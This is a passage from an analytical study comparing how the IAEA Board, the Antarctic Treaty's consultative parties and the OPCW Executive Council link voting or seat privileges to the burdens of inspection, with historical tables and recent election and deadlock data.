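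In the declarations reproduced in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), the West German government insisted that verification leave the rights of Euratom and its members unaffected. It called for negotiations between the European Commission and the IAEA, and announced that it would postpone ratification because it wanted the matter settled first.

All of Euratom's members had to consent to those negotiations, including France, which had refused to sign the NPT. In return for its consent, France asked for an exemption from Euratom's inspections. It argued that an agreement with the IAEA would indirectly bring French plants under the agency's influence. France was using a decision right to seek less inspection, which is the reverse of accepting inspection in return for decision rights.

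In 1973, Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed an agreement under which Euratom's inspectors continued their work and the IAEA verified their findings, partly through its own inspections. The agreement took effect in February 1977 (the Ban Monitor, which tracks states' positions on nuclear weapons, gives this date for Italy's safeguards agreement). Japan belonged to no such organisation and insisted on terms comparable to Euratom's for its national inspection system.

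Industrial states also obtained limits on where inspectors could go. In 1970 the IAEA set up a committee, open to all its members, that spent more than a year working out the content of the new safeguards agreements. Under the resulting model, routine inspections take place at agreed "strategic points" in a plant, where inspectors can measure the flow of nuclear material without seeing the whole plant. A state can also refuse a particular inspector.

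Other limits were already clear in 1968, when US officials testified to the Senate. Safeguards would not apply to uranium mines or ore-processing plants. A state without nuclear weapons could develop a nuclear-powered submarine, because a submarine's reactor is not a weapon. Foster told the senators that there were no provisions for checking for clandestine activities. Craig Hosmer, a congressman who opposed the treaty, cited this gap as a reason to think the system completely inadequate.

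Hosmer had found a real weakness. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 raised doubts about IAEA safeguards and led governments to strengthen them. By mid-2025, 144 states had an additional protocol in force, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The limits of the early 1970s had made inspection easier for industrial states to accept, but less able to detect cheating.

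### Voluntary offers

The United States and Britain answered the complaint about competition more directly. In December 1967, President Johnson announced that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could also inspect American nuclear activities, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later, and the other three weapon states eventually did too.

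Under a *voluntary offer*, a weapon state gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency decides which of them to inspect. This limits the burden of inspection, because the state can leave a facility off the list or remove it later, and the agency may select only a few of those that remain. The IAEA has little reason to select many. If a country is already known to have nuclear weapons, accounting for the fuel in one of its civilian reactors gives inspectors almost no evidence about whether it is making more.

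In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities. Only a small share of those facilities were in the five nuclear-weapon states. For each of the five, the IAEA drew a conclusion only about nuclear material in "selected facilities". An American or Chinese plant outside the selection can therefore operate without international inspection, while a comparable plant in Japan must be under safeguards.

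The offers helped win over at least one government. ACDA reports that Canada, which had called the safeguards article "discriminatory", dropped its objection in September 1967 because it knew the American and British offers were coming. West Germany, Italy and Japan later ratified, although neither offer was yet a binding agreement. Britain's took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980. A promise of future inspection may have been enough for these three states, or they may have cared more about the Euratom arrangement and their own safeguards terms.

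The wider complaint about unequal treatment persists. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reported that the transparency and accountability of the nuclear-weapon states remained a central concern at a treaty meeting in 2024. States without nuclear weapons were frustrated mainly by the lack of progress on disarmament, which inspections of a few civilian plants were never likely to address.

### A larger Board, 1968–1973

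The NPT made the IAEA's Board more important, because it would oversee safeguards on the whole civilian nuclear industry of most countries. At the 1968 conference of states without nuclear weapons, delegates assumed that the agency would review the Board's composition in light of its "new responsibilities". They also recommended broader representation for developing countries. The United States had tried and failed to keep the conference from discussing the Board's composition. That autumn the IAEA's General Conference asked the Board to review its composition, and in 1969 the Board set up a committee open to all its members.

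The proposals, which Mayhew reconstructs from the agency's archives, disagreed about what should entitle a state to a secure seat.

- Pakistan argued that if permanent seats had to remain, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them.
- Belgium wanted to allocate seats by installed nuclear generating capacity, activity in the fuel cycle, and interest in or contribution to nuclear technology.
- Italy wanted to keep the existing formula, with its preference for the most advanced states, and add four designated and four elected seats.
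- The United Arab Republic (as Egypt was then called) proposed a Board of 31, with four seats for weapon states and the rest divided among regions.

Pakistan's plan, which found little support, would have given the greatest privilege to the states that the NPT exempted from inspection. Belgium's plan would have come closest to rewarding inspected states, because it counted reactors and fuel plants, the facilities that inspectors visit. But it would have counted reactors in France, which did not have to accept NPT inspections, the same as those in West Germany, which did. None of the proposals that Mayhew describes made acceptance of safeguards a condition for a seat.

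By February 1970 the committee had eight proposals and no prospect of consensus. Italy's revised formula had the most support, with 27 sponsors. The Soviet Union backed a smaller Board of 31 and warned that upsetting the political balance of the original Statute could discourage states from joining the NPT. Its allies objected most to the gains for Western Europe. Delegates evidently had a good idea of where the new permanent seats would go, since Poland spoke of the difficulty if the region received "two additional permanent seats".

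The Board sent five proposals to the General Conference without recommending any of them, although 20 of its 25 members supported the one based on Italy's proposal. The conference adopted that version by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. It came into force in June 1973 and changed the Board as follows.

| | Before June 1973 | After June 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Designated seats | 13 | 12 |
| Elected seats | 12 | 22 |
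| Total | 25 | 34 |
| Designated share | 52% | 35% |

The amendment abolished the three seats for producers and suppliers of assistance and added two for states with the most advanced technology. West Germany and Italy were the newcomers among the twelve designated members that autumn. Other regions also gained guaranteed elected seats. Latin America's rose from three to five, and Africa, which had shared three with the Middle East, got four of its own. The clearest bargain in the 1970 vote was therefore an exchange in which Western Europe gained two designated members and developing countries gained much of the large increase in elected ones.

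### Were the new seats a price for safeguards?

Italy used the NPT to argue for a permanent seat on the IAEA's Board, where, as an elected member, it sat for only two years in every six. According to an Italian foreign ministry memorandum of 20 September 1968 (MAE, 1968), the foreign minister told the Senate during a debate on the NPT that the treaty would make the IAEA more important and that Italy's leading position in civil nuclear technology justified a permanent seat.

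In August the ministry instructed its embassies to seek support for revising Article VI. It told the embassies in London and Washington to remind the two governments of their general assurances, given during the NPT negotiations, that they would protect Italy's interests at the IAEA. Those embassies were also to point out that a favourable response could speed up Italy's ratification of the treaty.

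The United States did not accept the offer because it feared that other countries would make similar claims, that a larger Board would work less well, and that a revision would endanger a balance that favoured Western interests. Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official, instead suggested a permanent consultative committee on NPT matters within the IAEA, with permanent seats for Italy and West Germany. Italy found this inadequate because the committee would only advise and would not change the Board's powers. ACDA also recorded that Rostow called Italy's plan a mistake and offered a permanent committee seat, so the American and Italian documents agree on the main point.

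By 1970 the United States supported the formula that gave Italy its seat. It may have done so to secure Italy's ratification. More likely, pressure from developing countries had made some enlargement unavoidable, and the United States preferred a version that also brought in two allies. No document discussed here shows the United States or the other members accepting Italy's terms.

The dates of ratification give another way to test the idea.

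| State | Place on the 1973 Board | Ratified or joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Designated | 1969 |
| Sweden | Elected | 1970 |
| Australia | Designated | 1973 |
| West Germany | Designated | 1975 |
| Italy | Designated | 1975 |
| Belgium | None | 1975 |
| Netherlands | None | 1975 |
| Japan | Designated | 1976 |
| South Africa | Designated | 1991 |
| France | Designated | 1992, as a weapon state |
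| India | Designated | Never |

West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands all ratified at the same time. They belonged to Euratom and had signed its agreement with the IAEA in 1973, which explains the shared timing much better than a bargain of Board seats for ratification. West Germany had publicly asked for that agreement. West Germany and Italy ratified within two years of taking their seats, which is consistent with a bargain, but Belgium and the Netherlands had no seat on the 1973 Board.

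Japan is the most useful comparison. It faced the same commercial disadvantages as West Germany but had held a designated seat since 1957, so the enlargement gave it no new seat in return for accepting full safeguards. It still ratified the treaty, a year later than the Europeans. France, India and South Africa all held designated seats in 1973 without having joined the treaty.

For West Germany, the evidence shows only that the seat and ratification came close together in time. For Italy, it shows that the government proposed the trade and got the seat, but not that the other side agreed to the trade. As with Canada and Japan, a large civilian nuclear industry led to both the privilege and the burden.

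The one benefit industrial states demonstrably received for accepting full safeguards was a lighter form of inspection. States have since accepted a heavier burden without receiving seats in return. The additional protocol has widened inspectors' access since the late 1990s, but the number of designated seats in force has not changed since China joined.

The NPT gives members of the IAEA Board one decision right, a veto over amendments, which states without nuclear weapons can hold only if they accept safeguards. Many governments disliked the draft treaty's rules on amendments, so Foster proposed a change. Under the final text, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty and every other party that is on the Board when the amendment is circulated. Germany and Japan have designated seats on the Board, so each has a nearly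 permanent veto over changes to the treaty under which inspectors visit its plants. India also has a designated seat but no veto, because it never joined the treaty.

Even this veto is poor evidence that states gained decision rights in return for accepting a heavier inspection burden. Elected members of the Board have it while they serve, including states with almost nothing to inspect, and the five weapon states have it permanently without having to accept safeguards. The parties have never amended the treaty.

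## Consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty

Most of the states with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty had to do research on the continent to get it. The voting states also send the inspectors, whereas the IAEA uses its own staff.

Twelve states signed the treaty in 1959. They demilitarised Antarctica, banned nuclear tests there, guaranteed freedom of research and set aside the territorial claims that seven of them had made. The treaty now has 58 parties, but only 29 are *consultative parties*, which take part in decisions at an annual meeting. According to Ferrada's *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, the meeting adopts a decision if no consultative party formally objects. A single consultative party can therefore block a decision. The other 29 parties may attend but have no vote. Before 1983, non-consultative parties could not attend.

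### How a state earns a vote

Article IX of the treaty gives the twelve original signatories a permanent right to take part in decisions, whatever they do in Antarctica. A state that joins later has this right only while it demonstrates its interest "by conducting substantial scientific research activity there", such as setting up a scientific station or sending an expedition. *Achieving Consultative Party Status*, a 2017 editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, suggests that the founders thought this arrangement reasonable because they had already shown a serious interest in the continent, unlike most of the world, and assumed that they were best able to manage it.

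The treaty does not specify who decides whether a state has done enough research to qualify for consultative status. The question first arose in 1977, when Poland, a party since 1961, applied after building a station. *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* (Shibata, 2024) recounts that Britain wanted the existing consultative parties to *admit* new ones, while the United States wanted them only to *acknowledge* that a state had met the test. If every state that does enough research has a right to the status, the existing consultative parties should not refuse a qualified state for other reasons. But a candidate can hardly assess its own research. *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty* (Pannatier, 1994) quotes the lawyer Watts, who thought it inappropriate for a state to approve itself and then "just turn up as of right".

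Under the procedure adopted for Poland, the candidate sends evidence of its research to the US government, the treaty's depositary, which circulates it to the consultative parties. They then meet to decide whether to "acknowledge" that the candidate has met the test, and all of them must agree. The procedure used the American word, but because it required unanimity, it worked much like the admission vote Britain had wanted. The consultative parties may also urge a candidate to approve the measures they have already adopted, and every applicant up to the early 1990s promised to do so.

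The parties have since added to the rules three times.

- In 1987 they listed the information that a candidate should provide: its past research, its current and planned research, and the institutions responsible. They did not say how much research was enough.
- Since 1998 a candidate must first be bound by the treaty's Environmental Protocol, which bans commercial mining and requires states to assess the environmental impact of their activities.
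- In 2017 they adopted new guidelines on the procedure and the evidence, after turning down an application from Venezuela the year before. The guidelines count results such as papers in peer-reviewed journals. Shibata asks whether this is a major departure from the treaty, which refers to research activity "there", in Antarctica.

The 1998 rule comes closer than the IAEA Statute's rules on designated seats to making a decision right conditional on inspection. The Environmental Protocol provides for inspections of states' compliance, so a newcomer that wants a vote has to accept them. In practice this adds little to the inspection burden, because the treaty itself already requires every party to admit inspectors.

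### Governments as inspectors

Article VII of the treaty opens all of Antarctica to inspection, including stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft where they load or unload. Parties must also give advance notice of their activities, so inspectors can compare what they find with what was declared. According to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, the negotiators added both duties to verify that states were keeping their other commitments under the treaty.

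According to the Australian Antarctic Program, only consultative parties may appoint inspectors, whom the treaty calls observers. Inspectors can arrive without warning. Inspections were originally meant to enforce demilitarisation, and the Environmental Protocol added the aim of environmental protection, according to a US government handbook, *Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty*. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) describes inspection and information exchange as the main components of "mutual assurance" in a treaty negotiated during the Cold War.

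The right to inspect is thus part of the privilege of being a consultative party, but any state with a station is subject to inspection, whether or not it has a vote. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* reports that in 2005 Britain, Peru and Australia jointly visited 14 working stations, eight closed ones and five historic sites. One of the stations they inspected belonged to the Czech Republic, which had no right to send inspectors of its own until it became a consultative party in 2014.

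Inspections are infrequent. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* counts just over 50 between 1961 and 2015, or about one a year, most of them since 1980. Twenty-three states had taken part, including all twelve signatories. The six consultative parties that had not were Bulgaria, Ecuador, India, Poland, Ukraine and Uruguay, all of which gained their votes later than the signatories.

Cost is the most likely reason. The treaty has no inspectorate, so a government that wants to inspect must send its own people to some of the most remote buildings in the world. The 2005 team travelled on a Royal Navy icebreaker. States have increasingly shared such trips to save money, but inspections still require ships or aircraft, so the right to inspect is more useful to the United States than to Uruguay.

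Antarctic inspections place a lighter burden on the inspected state than nuclear safeguards do. In January 2026 the United States inspected several stations, including ones run by Australia, China, India and Russia. Five American observers flew by helicopter to Russia's Progress station and stayed for a little over three hours, according to *Инспекция из США ознакомилась с работой антарктической станции Прогресс*, from the Russian news agency TASS. They looked at laboratories, the radio room, living quarters, and the power and waste systems, and asked about the tractor convoys that supply another Russian station inland. The Russian institute that runs the station called the visit friendly and said it had confirmed that the work there met international requirements. This account comes from the inspected side. A research station probably also has fewer commercial secrets to lose than a company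 that builds reactors.

States with a vote in Antarctica also tend to be inspected, mostly because building a station strengthens a state's case for a vote and gives inspectors something to visit. But Article IX makes the vote depend on research, and it has no clause removing the vote from a state that turns inspectors away.

### Building a station to get a vote

For many years, the consultative parties expected a candidate to have a permanent station and did not accept joint expeditions as sufficient evidence of interest. In 1989 they could not agree that Ecuador had done enough research. Ecuador opened a station in the South Shetland Islands the following March, and the parties accepted its application in November. Ecuador very likely built the station in large part to gain a vote.

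Uruguay and Peru also set up bases to meet the test. All three countries had other reasons to be in Antarctica. They believed their proximity or historical rights gave them an interest in it, and they hoped for a share of any resources. Pannatier calls their scientific contribution modest and the quality of their programmes "questionable".

The expectation also led states to build in the same few parts of Antarctica, those that are easiest to reach, especially the South Shetlands. About half of all stations are in the northern Antarctic Peninsula and its offshore islands. Most stations stand on scarce ice-free ground on the coast, where penguins and seals also breed.

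The parties made exceptions. They accepted Brazil and India in 1983, although neither country had a station when the parties considered its application. In 1990 they accepted the Netherlands, which had no station and no plans to build one, because Dutch scientists had worked in many parts of Antarctica, often with other countries' expeditions. Ukraine took over a British station in 1996 and became a consultative party in 2004. A station is no longer formally required, but a candidate without one still has more to prove.

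### Counting papers instead of beds

*Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status* (2016), part of a British Antarctic Survey programme, tested whether stations are good evidence of research. It compared the number of beds at each country's stations with the number of scientific papers the country produced. A search of the Scopus database found 13,701 papers from 2011 to 2015 that mentioned Antarctica or the seas around it. The search excluded the yeast *Candida antarctica*, which had accounted for about 1,000 papers in an early trial. Each paper counted once for every country with at least one author on it.

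The countries with stations produced an average of 6.8 papers per bed over the five years, ranging from 0.29 to 41.3. The Netherlands had the highest figure because its researchers used a British station. Most countries with large research programmes showed a consistent relationship between beds and papers. Argentina, Chile and Russia produced far fewer papers per bed than the others. Argentina and Chile maintain civilian communities in Antarctica, and all three countries run many separate stations. Countries with small programmes showed no obvious relationship between beds and papers. This finding matters most for the voting rule, because new applicants usually have small programmes.

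The study then tested three direct measures of research. The number of citations per paper did not differ significantly between consultative parties and other countries. Saudi Arabia had a very high average because of one paper on climate modelling. The total number of papers did separate the two groups, as did *national focus*, the share of a country's scientific output that concerns Antarctica. National focus is fairer to small countries because it does not depend on how much science they do overall.

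The median consultative party published 397 papers and had a national focus of 0.181%. The Czech Republic, the newest consultative party, published 153 papers and had a focus of 0.149%. Canada, Denmark and Switzerland, which had neither a vote nor a station, at least roughly matched the Czech Republic on both measures. Canada published 713 papers, Denmark had a focus of 0.185%, and Switzerland published more papers than the Czech Republic with about the same focus. About five of the 29 consultative parties published fewer than roughly 100 papers in five years, and some consultative parties scored low on both measures.

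These figures are good evidence that the voting rule excluded some active research countries and included some fairly inactive ones. They are less useful as a replacement for the rule. The bed counts left out ships, which some countries use instead of stations, and a keyword search misses papers on subjects such as cosmology that rely on work in Antarctica without naming it in the abstract. More fundamentally, researchers can write a paper about Antarctica at home, from satellite images or old data. The study treats this as progress because it spares the environment. But the treaty requires research activity "there", so a government could accept all the study's figures and still object to consultative status for Canada.

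No independent body is willing to settle such disputes. The parties have asked the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, an international body, several times for an opinion on the quality of candidates' research. According to *Achieving Consultative Party Status*, the committee refused because the task was too political.

The treaty's wording also implies that a later member should lose its vote when its research stops. No state has lost its vote this way. All the consultative parties that Pannatier listed in 1994 were still on Shibata's list thirty years later. East Germany is the only consultative party to have dropped out, when it merged with West Germany. The parties have never agreed on a way to review whether a member still does enough research, and even if they did, the member under review could presumably block the decision. In practice, the research requirement therefore applies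 only when a state seeks a vote, after which its vote is as secure as a founder's.

### The challenge at the United Nations

In 1983 developing countries put the "Question of Antarctica" on the agenda of the UN General Assembly, which debated it every year for at least the next decade. Malaysia led the challenge. Its ambassador, Zain-Azraai, objected that only the consultative parties made decisions, and that they claimed authority over all activity in Antarctica and answered to no other body. Critics called the system a closed club of rich and powerful states. Many wanted to treat Antarctica as the common heritage of mankind, and some proposed a universal regime like the one for the deep seabed. The Assembly passed several resolutions, but some Antarctic states refused to take part in the votes.

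The complaint was partly about the cost of consultative status, since a polar station is a heavy expense for a developing country. The legal scholar Auburn had already argued in 1982 that the research requirement discouraged such countries from joining the treaty, because they would have no say in its decisions.

Caflisch, another lawyer, did not see why doing research should entitle some states to more say over the environmental rules that the parties went on to make. He accepted that giving votes only to states that did research might have been fair when science was the main business in Antarctica.

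Defenders of the treaty replied that any UN member could join it and that its parties already represented most of the world's population. They also argued that states with direct knowledge of Antarctica should make the decisions, and that these states had kept it peaceful for 30 years. Pannatier finds these arguments strong enough to make most of the criticism unjustified. But his own account of the admissions gives the critics some support. The first two successful applicants, Poland and West Germany, had done significantly more research than several of the states that followed, including Brazil, India, China, Uruguay and Ecuador. He thinks the parties relaxed the test in some cases because of the criticism at the UN, which they could weaken by admitting leading developing countries.

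The dates of the admissions fit this explanation.

| Period | States that became consultative parties | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | The twelve signatories | 12 |
| 1977–1981 | Poland, West Germany | 14 |
| 1983–1985 | Brazil, India, China, Uruguay | 18 |
| 1987–1990 | East Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland, Peru, South Korea, Ecuador, Netherlands | 26 (after German reunification) |
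| 1991–2014 | Bulgaria, Ukraine, Czech Republic | 29 |

India joined the treaty on 19 August 1983, considered itself entitled to a vote from that day, and received one on 12 September. Poland had waited 16 years for its vote. Brazil and India were both influential in the developing world, and the voting parties accepted them in the year the UN debate started. From that year, the voting parties also let parties without a vote attend their meetings, partly because those parties had grown in number and wanted a closer role.

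These concessions did not change who held the power to decide, but they made it harder to accuse the treaty parties of being a closed club, because some of the most important developing countries were now members. In 1993 Pannatier described the UN debate as "slowly dying". Malaysia itself later joined the treaty but still had no vote in 2024. In a law thesis, *The Antarctic Treaty System*, Bingham (2002) concluded that the system had enough legitimacy to protect the environment but might lose it if the parties did not deal with their problems in time.

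### The deadlock of 2022–2026

The parties have not accepted a new consultative party since the Czech Republic in 2014. Belarus applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021. The pandemic delayed Belarus's application, and in February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine with support from Belarus. Russia and Ukraine are both consultative parties, so each can block any candidate. Also in 2022, Russia and China questioned whether Canada had done enough research in Antarctica. The parties considered both applications again in 2023, 2024 and 2025 and reached no agreement on either. The communiqué from the 2025 meeting in Milan, which the Italian research institute OGS published, covers the lack of agreement in one sentence.

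The Daily Maverick (2026), a South African news outlet, reports that Ukraine has blocked Belarus's application, and China and Russia have blocked Canada's. Ferrada adds that the two applications, though formally unrelated, became linked, so that opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely.

The official report of the 2024 meeting in Kochi gives three kinds of reason for not granting Belarus and Canada consultative status. Some parties doubted the quality of Belarus's science and the diversity of its programme. Some thought Canada had reported too few activities in Antarctica. Many also said they did not expect agreement on Belarus "under current political circumstances". Ferrada regards this phrase as a turning point because the official record had never before openly given world politics as a reason.

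Ukraine and some European states tried to find a legal basis for refusing Belarus. As Shibata reconstructs their argument, the treaty's preamble refers to the UN Charter and therefore to its ban on the use of force, and a state that breaks the ban elsewhere also threatens peace in Antarctica. Article X obliges parties to make efforts to ensure that nobody acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles, and the procedure for accepting new members refers to that article. On this reading, the parties may turn Belarus away because of its part in the war.

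Shibata finds the reasoning "extremely tenuous" because Article X concerns activity in Antarctica and Belarus's offence was in Europe. He also fears the precedent, since any future candidate could face an objection over human rights or some other alleged breach of the Charter. The rule would also be unfair because it would apply only to candidates. Belarus would be denied a vote for helping with an invasion, while Russia, which carried out the invasion, would keep a permanent one. Shibata would confine the objection to a candidate that is actively helping one consultative party attack another. He also suggests that Ukraine, as the victim, may have a separate right under general international law to withhold its consent.

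In May 2026 the parties met in Hiroshima and considered Belarus and Canada again, together with Türkiye. They put off Colombia's application for procedural reasons. Japan, the host, asked them to judge each candidate on its own merits. Russia objected that Canada had no infrastructure of its own in Antarctica and no fully developed national programme. Other parties complained that Belarus's research was hard to find, covered a narrow area and involved little cooperation with anyone but Russia. Türkiye had strong support, but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) reports no consensus on any of the three. It encourages them to keep trying, which they can do at the next meeting, in South Korea in May 2027.

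The reasons given in Hiroshima for refusing Canada were mainly scientific, and some were reasonable. Canada publishes a great deal about Antarctica but does less there than its papers suggest. But the Netherlands got its vote in 1990 without a station, and Canada was publishing more papers than most consultative parties ten years before this refusal. To apply the test consistently, the parties would have to explain that difference or stop relying on Canada's lack of infrastructure, but the consensus rule doesn't require them to do either. A government that objects for political reasons need only present its objection as a doubt about the science, and nobody can show that the doubt is unfounded because the treaty never defines "substantial".

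The parties negotiate largely in private, but they published the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting less than a month after it, possibly faster than ever, according to *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026).

Consensus has the same effect on other decisions that are supposed to be based on evidence. At the Hiroshima meeting, an overwhelming majority wanted to give emperor penguins special protection after a scientific assessment found the species endangered. China and Russia opposed the proposal and it failed, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. *Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates* (Hong, 2025) describes the two countries blocking new marine reserves in a related Antarctic body from 2021 to 2024, partly on the grounds that the science was insufficient.

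The consensus rule also complicates decisions on membership, because a new member can block anything the others want to do, whereas under majority voting it would only slightly dilute their votes. Even a consultative party that has no quarrel with Canada or Türkiye therefore has some reason to set a high standard for "substantial" research, although it may never have met that standard itself.

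## Council seats for chemical industry and for test-ban monitoring

Two treaties come closer than the IAEA Statute or the Antarctic Treaty to matching seats with the burdens of inspection and monitoring. The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves council seats for states with large chemical industries, which are also the industries its inspectors visit. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), a region choosing its council members may take into account the monitoring stations a state hosts.

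### Inspections that follow the plants

Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so the Convention regulates civilian plants as well as arsenals. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called *schedules*. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Industry uses the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 more widely, and often produces those in Schedule 3 in large quantities. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk.

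Each state declares its plants that handle more than set quantities of chemicals, and OPCW inspectors check a sample of them. For the fourth category, the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) gives the threshold as 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. The rules apply to American, Chinese and Russian plants as they do to Japanese ones, whereas the NPT exempts the nuclear-weapon states from compulsory safeguards.

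A plant's chance of being inspected depends heavily on what it makes, as the 2024 figures in OPCW (2025) show. The last two columns are calculated from the OPCW totals.

| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections as a share of plants | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
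| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 11 |

At these rates, inspectors would visit a Schedule 2 plant every five or six years and a plant in the last category about once in 32 years. All the plants open to inspection were in 80 of the 193 member states, so the other 113 had no sites subject to routine industry inspection.

Japan and Britain publish their own counts. Japan's come from METI, its economy and trade ministry, and Britain's exclude defence sites and old weapons.

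| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Since 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16 | 8 | 17 | About 380 |
| Britain, industrial plants | 5 | 9 | 3 | 149 |

The number of inspections varies widely from year to year, partly because the OPCW picks many of the plants at random. Britain had one more inspection than Japan in 2024, but over nearly three decades Japan, which has the larger industry, has had more than twice as many as Britain. The burden also falls as a country's industry shrinks. Britain declared 153 plants in the bulk organic category in 1998 and 66 in 2025.

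A Japanese company gets about ten days' notice of a visit, which lasts two and a half to five days. METI says that each inspection takes two to three weeks including preparation, and that Japan has joined talks on reforming industry inspections partly to reduce the burden on its companies. In 2025 Japan received its first inspection in six years that involved chemical analysis, and a Japanese laboratory ran its own parallel analysis.

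This is a moderate burden by the standards of nuclear safeguards, and most of the follow-up is paperwork. None of the 200 inspections in 2024 left an "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for an unresolved question about a plant. Inspectors identified issues that needed further attention in 11 inspections and recommended adding information to the declarations in 108.

The states that once had chemical weapons carried a much heavier burden. Eight states declared a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors had to verify their destruction. The last declared stockpile, in the United States, was destroyed by July 2023. Albania and Libya were among the eight, but admitting inspectors to its arsenal does not entitle a state to a reserved seat under the Convention.

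### The sixteen industry seats

Paragraph 23 of *Article VIII* divides the Executive Council's 41 seats among regions and reserves some of each region's seats for the states "with the most significant national chemical industry".

| Region | Seats | Of which for industry |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
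| Alternating between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

Each region proposes its own members, and the Conference elects them for two years, with no rule against consecutive terms. The ranking of industries is supposed to rest on "internationally reported and published data", which would have satisfied Egypt's demand in the IAEA negotiations that states claiming superiority should prove it. But the industry seats go to the states with the largest industries only "as a rule", and the regional group must also take "other regional factors" into account. The treaty also requires "due regard" for political and security interests. A region could cite this wording to pass over its largest chemical producer.

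Inspections take place wherever there are chemical plants, while the industry seats go to the states with the largest chemical industries in each region. The state with the third-largest industry in Africa therefore qualifies for a seat, but the state with the sixth-largest in the Western group does not, although the Western state probably has many more plants to inspect. Eastern Europe has only one industry seat, the fewest of any region, so its second-largest producer does not qualify even if its industry is large.

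Article VIII does not make an industry seat depend on accepting inspection. Under a separate provision described by NTI, the Conference can suspend the rights of a state that breaks the Convention, on the Council's recommendation. In 2021 it suspended Syria's vote and its right to stand for the Council. A state that turned inspectors away might lose an industry seat this way, but it could equally lose an ordinary one. Industry seats and inspection are therefore linked by a common cause, a large chemical industry, just as advanced nuclear technology links the two for Canada and Japan at the IAEA. The link is tighter than at the IAEA, because no holder of an industry seat has a treaty exemption like that of the nuclear-weapon states.

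If they voted together, the holders of the 16 industry seats could block any decision on a matter of substance, which takes 14 votes. Passing one takes 28, so neither they nor the other 25 members could do it alone. Unlike the IAEA's designated members, the industry members could block action against a state that breaks the rules, not just a budget.

Members can also use their seats to influence the number of routine inspections, because the budget that the Council submits to the Conference sets that number. There were 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and has never fully recovered. The 2024 budget provided for 200. That year, governments also held informal consultations on how to select Schedule 2 plants and on giving companies longer notice. An industrial state that finds inspections expensive therefore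 has a forum to argue for fewer, although any savings would go to every state with plants, not only to Council members.

A state can also gain influence through its financial contributions. In November 2026 the OPCW was short a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of missing American payments, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. As of October the United States had paid 20% of its €17 million contribution for the year, and the Director-General announced a pause in operations for December. The largest contributor can therefore disrupt the inspectorate well before it owes two years' contributions, the point at which it would lose its vote.

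### Russia loses its seat

Elections to the Council are a formality when a regional group puts forward exactly as many candidates as it has seats. This helps the states with the largest industries keep their seats, and Russia had always held one until 2024. Russia almost certainly has the largest chemical industry in Eastern Europe, so on a plain reading of paragraph 23 it should normally hold the region's one industry seat.

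In November 2023 four states competed for three Eastern European seats. Russia came last, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023) reported. It received 65 of the 66 votes it needed, and then lost three more elections.

| Election | Elected from Eastern Europe | Term |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 2024–2026 |
| November 2024 | Czechia, North Macedonia | 2025–2027 |
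| November 2025 | Slovakia, Slovenia, Ukraine | 2026–2028 |
| November 2026 | Estonia, Poland | 2027–2029 |

Russia's support in elections to the OPCW Executive Council fell to 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in 2026, when Poland received 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. The 2025 election was contested because Russia's regional group could not agree on a slate, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*. Armenia also lost that year.

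The winners attributed Russia's defeats to its conduct, not to the size of any state's industry. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributed the 2023 result to a change in how most members viewed Russia's aggression against Ukraine and its violations of the Convention. After the 2026 vote, Ukraine's foreign minister said that a state that systematically violated the Convention could not oversee it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*.

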